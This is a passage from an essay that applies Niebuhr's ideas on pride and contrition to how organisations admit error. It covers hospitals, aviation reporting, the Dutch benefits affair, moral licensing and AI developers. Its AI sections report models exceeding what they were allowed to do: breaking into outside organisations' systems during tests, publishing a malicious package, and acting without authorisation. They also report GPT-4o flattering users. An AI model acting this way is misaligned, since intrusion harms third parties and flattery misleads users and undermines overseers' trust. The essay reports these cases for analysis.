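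The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to protect people who publish confidential information about risks after all other channels have failed. The last request was the most controversial, because granting it would let employees judge when a company's own procedures had failed.

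Legislators have since turned parts of the letter into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with the problem. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on their response to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors every quarter. This duty to reply is stronger than the State Department's because a single reply doesn't satisfy it.

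However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers the same danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether people are using the SB 53 protection, because the attorney general is not due to publish the first anonymised summary of reports until 2027.

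In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. Legal protection against retaliation for such reports was due to follow in August 2026. In the US, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover far more people than SB 53, including contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it lapses unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

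All these laws protect whistleblowers, people who report a danger or a breach of the rules, but a dissenter may have neither to report. Suppose an employee thinks her company is too confident of its own caution and should not be training its next model at all. She is accusing it of pretension in Niebuhr's sense, which breaks no law. Under SB 53 she would have to present her objection as a specific danger, and she might then lose the argument over the details. State Department employees can send such a complaint to the secretary and are owed an answer, but no law gives her the same right.

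She can still join with colleagues and go public, as employees did in July 2026 with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators two months later, but we can't be confident that the letter caused this. The Hugging Face intrusion became public in the same month and would have put the companies under pressure even without the letter.

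## What happens after an organisation admits it was wrong?

A dissenter or an outside critic can prove that an organisation was wrong without changing what it does. The organisation still has to respond, and people tend to call almost any response an admission of error. Suppose the imaginary drug company finally accepts that its product injured patients. It can then do four separate things:

- It can report the error, by telling the regulator about injuries the regulator did not know of.
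- It can explain how the error came about.
- It can apologise to the patients and accept the blame.
- It can change its conduct, so that the error is less likely to happen again.

A contrite company, in the sense described earlier, would do all four and repair the harm. Real organisations often do only one or two. A company might report an error because the law requires it but never apologise, or apologise movingly but change nothing.

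### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Some of the best evidence on the effects of admitting a mistake comes from medicine, because hospitals keep careful records of who sues them. Doctors have traditionally had a strong reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, since a patient who hears about one may go to a lawyer.

In July 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a policy of investigating each patient's claim, admitting any error they found and offering compensation. If they found no error, they explained their reasons to the patient and fought the claim if they had to. By early 2003 they had tied these investigations to their safety work, so that a mistake could lead to a change in procedure as well as a payment.

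*Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
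| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by about 59 per cent as a share of the hospitals' revenue, but the study had no comparison group. Michigan had passed laws restricting malpractice suits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Still, the hospitals' own forecasters had expected a steady rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than a quarter lower, which suggests that the programme contributed something.

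Michigan also had unusual advantages. The university employed nearly all the doctors and owned the company that insured them, so it could usually settle claims in its own name. A doctor could therefore admit a mistake without appearing in the national database of malpractice payments.

About 32 patients a year received money under the new policy, down from 53 before. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer injuries, or that an honest explanation satisfied some people who would once have sued. It is also possible that the hospitals, which decided for themselves whether they had made an error, were too lenient, as Niebuhr would have expected of a present self judging its past self.

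Six Massachusetts hospitals later adopted a similar programme that also covered patients who had not complained. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, examined 989 cases of harm from 2013 to 2015 and found that only 5 per cent led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. Nine per cent met the hospitals' criteria for compensation, and the median payment was $75,000.

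*In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology* (Duff-Brown, 2017) reports that the hospitals judged that their care had met the proper standard in about three quarters of these cases, so they had nothing to apologise for. Earlier research found a similar proportion. Staff spent much of their time explaining to patients that the care had been proper, which they might otherwise have suspected was a cover-up. The investigations also led to practical changes, such as coloured socks for patients likely to fall and radio tags for surgical sponges.

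Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, used a stronger design and got a more modest result. They compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted the programme with trends at similar hospitals that had not. Some of the four did better on new claims and legal defence costs, none did worse, and most other outcomes did not change significantly. Candour did not ruin these hospitals, but other hospitals would probably save less than Michigan did. Michigan's results may also be hard to copy. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*, note that organisations that followed the early adopters have often struggled.

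### Why apology laws did less

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have tried to encourage doctors to apologise by passing laws that stop patients from using the apology as evidence in court.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested these laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using records from an insurer that covered 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Over eight years, the laws made no substantial difference to doctors who regularly performed surgery. Doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and the average payment to settle a claim against them rose. McMichael (2021) studied three specialties in *Insuring Apologies* and found that the laws raised doctors' malpractice insurance premiums by 10 to 16 per cent.

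This is probably because an apology also gives the patient information. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, she will probably find out anyway. But if her doctor should have sent her to a specialist and didn't, she may not know that anything went wrong until he apologises. She can't use his apology in court, but she can now look for other evidence.

The researchers did not know how many doctors apologised. Vanderbilt University's *Apology laws don't help doctors avoid malpractice payouts* (2017) explains that they assumed the laws led to more apologies. Their results are therefore evidence about the laws, and only indirectly about apologising.

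Another study, by Ho and Liu, found that patients received 13 per cent less in states with apology laws, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But Ho and Liu used a national database that lists only cases that ended in a payment, so it can't show whether a law leads more patients to sue. The insurer's records also included claims that patients dropped or lost, so they are better evidence about the total risk.

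The laws and the hospital programmes had different results partly because they encouraged different acts. Only five of the 39 state laws protect an admission of fault, according to Holland & Hart's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability*, while the rest protect only expressions of sympathy. Under those, a doctor can safely say he is sorry about the patient's pain, but not that he caused it by prescribing the wrong drug. The patient learns that something may be wrong but gets no explanation or offer of payment, and she may well feel angrier than if he had said nothing.

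In Michigan, the same patient would have received an explanation of the error and an offer of compensation. Experienced risk managers would also have helped her doctor, and McMichael and his colleagues think training in when and how to apologise explains much of the difference. Another reason may be that Michigan chose its policy and its leaders wanted it to work, whereas an apology law also applies to doctors who have no intention of being candid.

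All of these studies mostly measure what an admission costs whoever makes it. That cost matters because few hospitals will adopt a policy that bankrupts them. But a hospital could also reduce lawsuits by charming patients into accepting less than they deserve, and the figures would look just as good.

### Reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines, and a report to them could have saved Flight 514 even without an apology.

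The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but it also punished pilots who made them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976.

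The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. The form has a strip with the sender's name on it.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. NASA removes anything from the report that might identify the people involved, and warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.
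4. If the FAA hears about the mistake from another source, the pilot can use the strip to prove that he reported it. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets certain conditions.

A pilot qualifies for the waiver only if he sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found him in violation of the rules during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show he is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

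The FAA treats a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude", though a pilot who cares only about his licence has just as much reason to file one. The FAA doesn't need to find out whether he acted from shame or prudence, because other pilots learn about the hazard either way.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million safety reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that nobody can count the accidents the reports prevented.

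Anonymous reporting suits near misses, in which nobody has been hurt and the most useful thing a pilot can offer is information. It would treat victims poorly, because passengers who lost relatives would want to know whose mistake it was, and they could not learn that from a report without names. Excluding accidents keeps the promise of anonymity from obstructing an investigation.

### Why better units report more errors

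Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected to find that well-led hospital teams made fewer mistakes with drugs. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators identified drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, staff answered a survey about their managers and colleagues.

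The results were the opposite of what she had expected. Units whose members thought highly of their nurse manager had higher error rates, and the correlation between the errors found and how well the manager coached staff was 0.74. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most open unit, the manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

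Edmondson concluded that reported error rates reflected both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. Suppose one unit makes 50 errors and reports 40 of them, while another makes 80 and reports 20. The first unit is safer, but its record looks twice as bad. A hospital that punished units for high numbers would punish the better one, and the others would learn not to report their errors.

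Edmondson had some direct evidence for this. Errors known only because staff volunteered them were strongly related to good coaching (0.79). For errors that investigators also found in patients' charts, the relation was weaker (0.31) and could easily have been chance. But she studied only eight units, and she cautioned that her data could not separate the errors people made from those that came to light, so a unit with many reported errors may be honest, careless or both.

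Michigan's records fit her explanation. Hospital staff there reported 2,660 incidents in the financial year 2001 and 15,650 in 2008, while lawsuits became much rarer. The increase probably came from fuller reporting rather than from the hospitals becoming more dangerous.

The number of mistakes an organisation admits is a poor measure of how many it makes. To compare two organisations fairly, someone has to look for errors the same way in both, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings.

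### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state has fully admitted one of its worst recent errors and is still trying to repair the damage. From 2013 the tax authority used a computer system to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The system was trained on earlier claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a risk score. As Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), claimants who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores. The official who checked a high-scoring claim was not told the reason for its score.

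The tax authority used the score to choose whom to investigate, but its harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm. A parent who had left out a document or failed to pay a small part of the fees could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials thought she had acted deliberately, they could also refuse to let her pay in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

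Politicians had demanded toughness after a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, and the authority was so eager to protect honest taxpayers that it treated thousands of honest parents as cheats. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

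In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised, and on 15 January 2021 his whole cabinet resigned. The ministers lost little by this dramatic admission. They stayed on as caretakers until after an election already due in March, which Rutte's party won, and he led the next government too.

The state did change its conduct. A law passed in 2020 allows officials to make exceptions in cases of hardship, and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The government also planned to replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers from 2025, but postponed the change.

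Compensation has taken much longer than the apology. About 69,000 people applied, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Each of them receives at least €30,000. Ministers told the Dutch senate that the average compensation was about €40,400 and that more than €1.7 billion had been paid by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

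The main assessments are now complete, though about 7,400 parents had objected to theirs by February 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Many parents lost more than the standard payment covers. By March about 19,000 had applied for further compensation and 3,300 had received it. About 9,000 more were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to faster schemes.

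Ministers want to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but they may miss that deadline. One of the faster schemes, run by a foundation, was handling about 300 cases a month in September and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the memo, is the state secretary who has to speed it up.

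The repair may also have produced its own irony. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If correct, that is nearly half of the total. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings, and that this helped delay payments to real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

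After ruining people by distrusting them, the government had an obvious reason to trust the next applicants too readily. If this is why it stopped checking properly, the case meets Niebuhr's test, because a real wish to be generous hurt the people it was meant to help. Officials had given up the old policy's harshness but had apparently not learned to listen to colleagues who said that a policy was going wrong.

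The extent of the state's liability is also still unsettled. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The mother had received €197,092 and her three children €6,000 or €8,000 each, which the state considered enough. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the court treated the family as exceptional, so other children will not automatically win. The court found that officials could have foreseen how the debts would affect the whole family and had taken too little account of the children.

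### What AI developers have admitted

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. It praised foolish plans and encouraged people's anger. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. It published a short account the next day and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

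OpenAI's fuller account explains well what went wrong. The company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the influences that restrained flattery. The results of automated tests and a small user trial looked fine. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

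OpenAI identified a technical fault and also a mistaken confidence in its own measurements, much like the drug company's faith in its trials. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the test results looked good, and to announce even small updates. It offered nothing to anyone who had acted on the model's bad advice, and perhaps it had no way of finding them.

Anthropic's admissions in 2026 concerned more serious conduct. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one for internal use only, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, more than three months before the disclosure. How much Anthropic is to blame for that delay depends on when it noticed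 the incidents.

The misconfigured tests explain how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic seems to have thought the tests were only part of the problem. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic changed its conduct and lost time by doing so, though a pause is easier to reverse than a new rule.

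In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. As Edmondson's finding implies, a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search, so four disclosures do not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than a rival's. Nor do they show that Anthropic is more honest, because outsiders don't know how many incidents there were to disclose.

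It also matters who hears about an error first. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A detailed public explanation weeks later can't make up for such a delay, because the people responsible for a system can't examine it or warn the patients who use it until they know something has happened. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had at least discovered the intrusion on its own. The aviation system encourages quick reporting by requiring pilots to report a mistake within ten days if they want protection from punishment.

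### An expensive change

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do during internal tests.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model because of how it behaved in tests is better evidence of a change than any of the apologies. The company gave up, at least for a time, the income from a new product while its competitors were releasing theirs. If it had only wanted to look careful, it could have done something cheaper. The decision also fits what OpenAI promised in May 2025, a year in which it had released another model despite its testers' unease.

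OpenAI may have shelved the model mainly out of fear. Its agents had already broken into another company, a senator had opened an investigation, and one more incident could have been ruinous. The motive makes no immediate difference to the people the model might have harmed, but it would matter later if the investigations ended and OpenAI were again tempted to release such a model. The decision will also count for less if OpenAI releases the shelved model without fixing the fault.

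### An apology to the models

Anthropic has also apologised to its own models for any harm or wrong it may already have done them by mistake. The apology is in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic also says there that it does not know whether Claude has any moral status.

An apology that begins with "if" is usually a bad one, as when a politician is sorry if anyone took offence. The "if" in Anthropic's apology is more defensible, because nobody knows whether a language model can be wronged. But Anthropic does not name a particular act, so readers have no specific error to check.

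In its constitution, Anthropic offers something like an explanation. It writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that it still takes responsibility for its own choices. It has also changed some of its conduct, promising to preserve the models it has released and to interview them about their preferences before retiring them. These steps are fairly easy for it to take. It remains in the commercial race that it identifies as part of the problem, arguing that leaving the field to less careful developers would be worse.

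Nobody is well placed to accept Anthropic's apology. A patient in Michigan could reject the hospital's account and hire a lawyer, and Dutch parents could take the state to court. But if Claude said it forgave Anthropic, that would be weak evidence that it had been treated well, because Anthropic trained it on the document that contains the apology.

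## Can self-criticism become another form of self-righteousness?

A company that apologises to its own software may conclude, perhaps correctly, that it is more conscientious than its rivals. But it could then become as proud of its scruples as the Pharisee was of his fasts, and as slow to see what was wrong with them.

Niebuhr knew that his own theology could make people self-righteous, like the Sunday-school teacher in an old joke who finishes the parable of the Pharisee and the tax collector and says, "Now, children, let us thank God that we are not like that Pharisee." "There is no final guarantee against the spiritual pride of man," he wrote in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, and he thought people could be proud even of confessing that they were sinners.

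Suppose the imaginary drug company has apologised to its patients and accepted an outside panel, and its directors now give talks on how they learned to listen. Then doctors report that a second drug is injuring people. The directors may act sooner because they remember the first drug, or they may think that a company that listens as well as theirs would already know about any real problem. In the second case, they repeat the irony by ignoring the doctors out of pride in their humility, as they once did out of pride in their testing. The new pride is also harder to challenge, because they can answer any charge of arrogance by pointing to their apology.

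### Does doing good make people behave worse?

An official who uses the language of contrition to excuse a coup may do so deliberately. Moral licensing would be less deliberate. People would let themselves behave worse because they felt they had already proved their goodness.

In a 2001 experiment, Monin and Miller gave students a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. Students who did so were then more willing to say that a job in a male-dominated trade would suit a man better than a woman.

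Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants, and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that is right, the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62 per cent of people who have not. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured striking results.

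Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for publication bias in two ways. One method reduced the estimated moral licensing effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18. They suspected that the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, notes that Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated earlier studies, reproduced Monin and Miller's result but found a smaller effect. In another famous study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) reported that people who wrote about themselves using words such as "kind" then gave less to charity than people who used words such as "selfish". Blanken and three colleagues tried three times to reproduce findings from that paper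 and failed each time.

A larger analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), found that licensing is stronger when other people are watching. This suggests that people relax their standards partly because they have already impressed their audience. An organisation that criticises itself in public has an audience, so it may be more prone to licensing than a person who practises self-criticism in private.

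Moral licensing is probably real in some circumstances, but on present evidence its average effect is small and could be close to zero. Most of the experiments also tested individuals rather than organisations, and good deeds or good opinions rather than confessions. It is therefore reasonable to watch for licensing in an organisation that has just admitted a fault, but not to assume it.

### Responsible companies that misbehaved

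In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for the same effect in 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had behaved more responsibly towards employees, customers and communities tended to behave more irresponsibly later. The link was stronger when the chief executive cared more about displaying their morality in public.

The sample of 49 firms is small, and the firms were not randomly assigned to act responsibly. A company might start giving to charity because it expects a scandal, in which case the good deeds did not lead to the scandal. The finding about chief executives fits licensing better than it fits this explanation, because a leader who thinks a lot about looking good has more reason to keep count of good deeds. It also recalls Niebuhr's Pharisee, who prayed where others could see him. But the finding needs to be replicated in many more companies before anyone can rely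 on it.

### Advisers who came clean

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested something closer to self-criticism in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars and paid them more for accurate guesses. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, so they needed advice from other students who could examine it closely.

The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately and others more when the estimator guessed high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. In some of the pairs with a conflict, the estimator learned about it before guessing, and the adviser knew this.

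| | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict hidden | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave the most exaggerated advice. Estimators who were warned of the conflict were more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advice was $4 higher, so their extra caution did not make up for it. They earned less than estimators who had received no warning, and their advisers earned more.

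Two motives could explain this, and only the second is moral licensing. An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the estimator to discount his advice, or because he feels that he has given fair warning and can now say what he likes. The same researchers found support for both motives in a 2011 follow-up.

Disclosure can also improve behaviour. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the advisers could not give up the payment that tempted them, so they could be asked only for honesty, which was not enough.

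### Confession in Stalin's party

The Soviet Communist Party required its members to practise self-criticism, or *samokritika*. In *Samokritika Rituals in the Stalinist Central Committee, 1933–38* (1999), the historian J. Arch Getty studied how this worked among the party's leaders.

An official in trouble had to stand before his colleagues, admit his mistakes, accept their criticism and declare that the party had been right. Getty treats this as a ritual by which the elite affirmed its unity and its rules. The official could not spread the blame, because his colleagues would take that as a refusal to submit. If he performed well, he might keep a post, at least for a while.

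At a Central Committee meeting in early 1937, colleagues accused Nikolai Bukharin, once among the most powerful men in the party, of conspiring against the state. He refused to confess, saying he would not tell lies about himself. They treated his denials as further proof of guilt. The police arrested him, and the state shot him after a show trial in 1938.

Soviet officials probably confessed to more faults than the leaders of any democracy, but their confessions protected the party's central claim that it could not be wrong about the direction of history. Because each failure became the fault of the person confessing, famine and industrial accidents could cast doubt on any number of officials but not on the party's policy.

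Nonviolent organisations can do the same. The drug company's scientists might confess every quarter to late paperwork and missed targets, while an unspoken rule stops anyone from questioning whether the company's trials are better evidence than doctors' reports. These confessions would make the company look humble without challenging its pretension.

### Five tests

Niebuhr never gave a method for distinguishing real self-criticism from the kind that feeds pride. The following five tests are a new construction from his arguments, with some help from the experiments:

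1. **Does someone outside the organisation judge it?** Niebuhr thought a person could not acquit himself, because the self who judges may share the faults of the self on trial. Soviet self-criticism fails this test, since the party judged itself through its members.
2. **Does it admit faults in its present motives as well as its past acts?** Someone who condemns only what he did yesterday assumes that he is now fit to judge.
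3. **Does it accept a real limit on its conduct?** Contrition means giving up a pretension, and an organisation that has stopped trusting itself completely has less reason to refuse a limit.
4. **Does the admission cost it anything?** Niebuhr thought people could judge and forgive serious wrongs only if they suffered under the judgment themselves. Donnelly also cites research in which good acts that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to go on behaving well, though she says psychologists do not yet understand when each happens.
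5. **Is it fair to rivals and critics?** The Pharisee went wrong by comparing himself with the tax collector. If an organisation has really learned that it is fallible, it should be readier to admit that a critic was right or that a competitor does something better.

The earlier account of group contrition covered what an organisation owes after it has done harm. These five tests check whether its self-criticism is a kind of boasting, which can happen even if nobody has been hurt. They are better at finding failures than at proving success, because a company could pass all five on its lawyers' advice and then boast about passing.

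### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case, because the company openly criticised its own earlier promise and then dropped it. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each dangerous ability in an AI model would require. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models required safeguards that were not yet in place.

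The commitment always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same abilities without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the general commitment to pause. It commits Anthropic to some measures regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to adopt alone.

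Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it need wait only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has to catch up with them. The company also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

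### The case for an honest retreat

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than the company expected. For example, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done little. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had reported that nobody could yet meet its highest security standard.

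Anthropic concluded that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It could have kept the pledge and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said it had rejected this option because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to find that its models were not dangerous. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, perhaps for years. He did not think anyone had yet made an unreasonable judgment, but he had felt the pressure.

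This has the structure of one of Niebuhr's ironies. Anthropic made the pledge so that it would take danger seriously. The pledge's strictness was a real virtue, but it also gave the company a reason not to see the danger. If Karnofsky is right, removing the pledge could make the company's risk assessments more honest.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and invoke the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a pledge the company would not follow.

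### The case that it removed a constraint

Not all of the strongest critics thought Anthropic should have kept the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it. He objected to how Anthropic had used it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

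Habryka also pointed to written comments by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that missing them was an "exceedingly lazy" reading. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to pass binding ones.

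If this is right, Anthropic received much of the benefit of the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, and withdrew it when a sacrifice was near. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance, but insisted that being right to break a promise doesn't excuse anyone from the consequences of having made it.

Karnofsky conceded part of this. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible. But he was frustrated that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and feared this would make companies afraid to admit mistakes. Edmondson's hospital nurses had shown why that worry is fair. However, a nurse who reports a mistake is not asking to be released from a duty she promised to perform.

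### How the new policy does on the tests

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision about whether its models are safe enough. The policy requires an outside review only when a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the company has removed important information from its public report. But Anthropic let METR review its reports before the policy required it to, and METR corrected their wording.

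The roadmap has no such judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Williams and Freund call this sort of arrangement "grading its own homework".

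Anthropic's official reasons concern vague science, slow governments and the difficulty of the safeguards. All three may be true, and none is a fault in Anthropic. The company does not ask whether a business that makes its money from advanced models might too easily believe that the world is safer if it keeps building them.

Individual employees were more candid. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who said that he and others had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". But Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. Karnofsky also begins his post by saying that the views are his own. So the group has not committed itself to what these members confessed.

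Karnofsky's account of the pressure on his colleagues does concern present motives, but it points to a different remedy. If people have trouble judging fairly because so much depends on the verdict, an institution can lower the stakes or give the decision to someone else. Anthropic mainly lowered the stakes, which removes the temptation to deny a danger in order to avoid a pause, but not the ordinary commercial temptation to describe a product as safer than it is. METR later found that the public report was more reassuring than the private one, which suggests that the commercial temptation remained.

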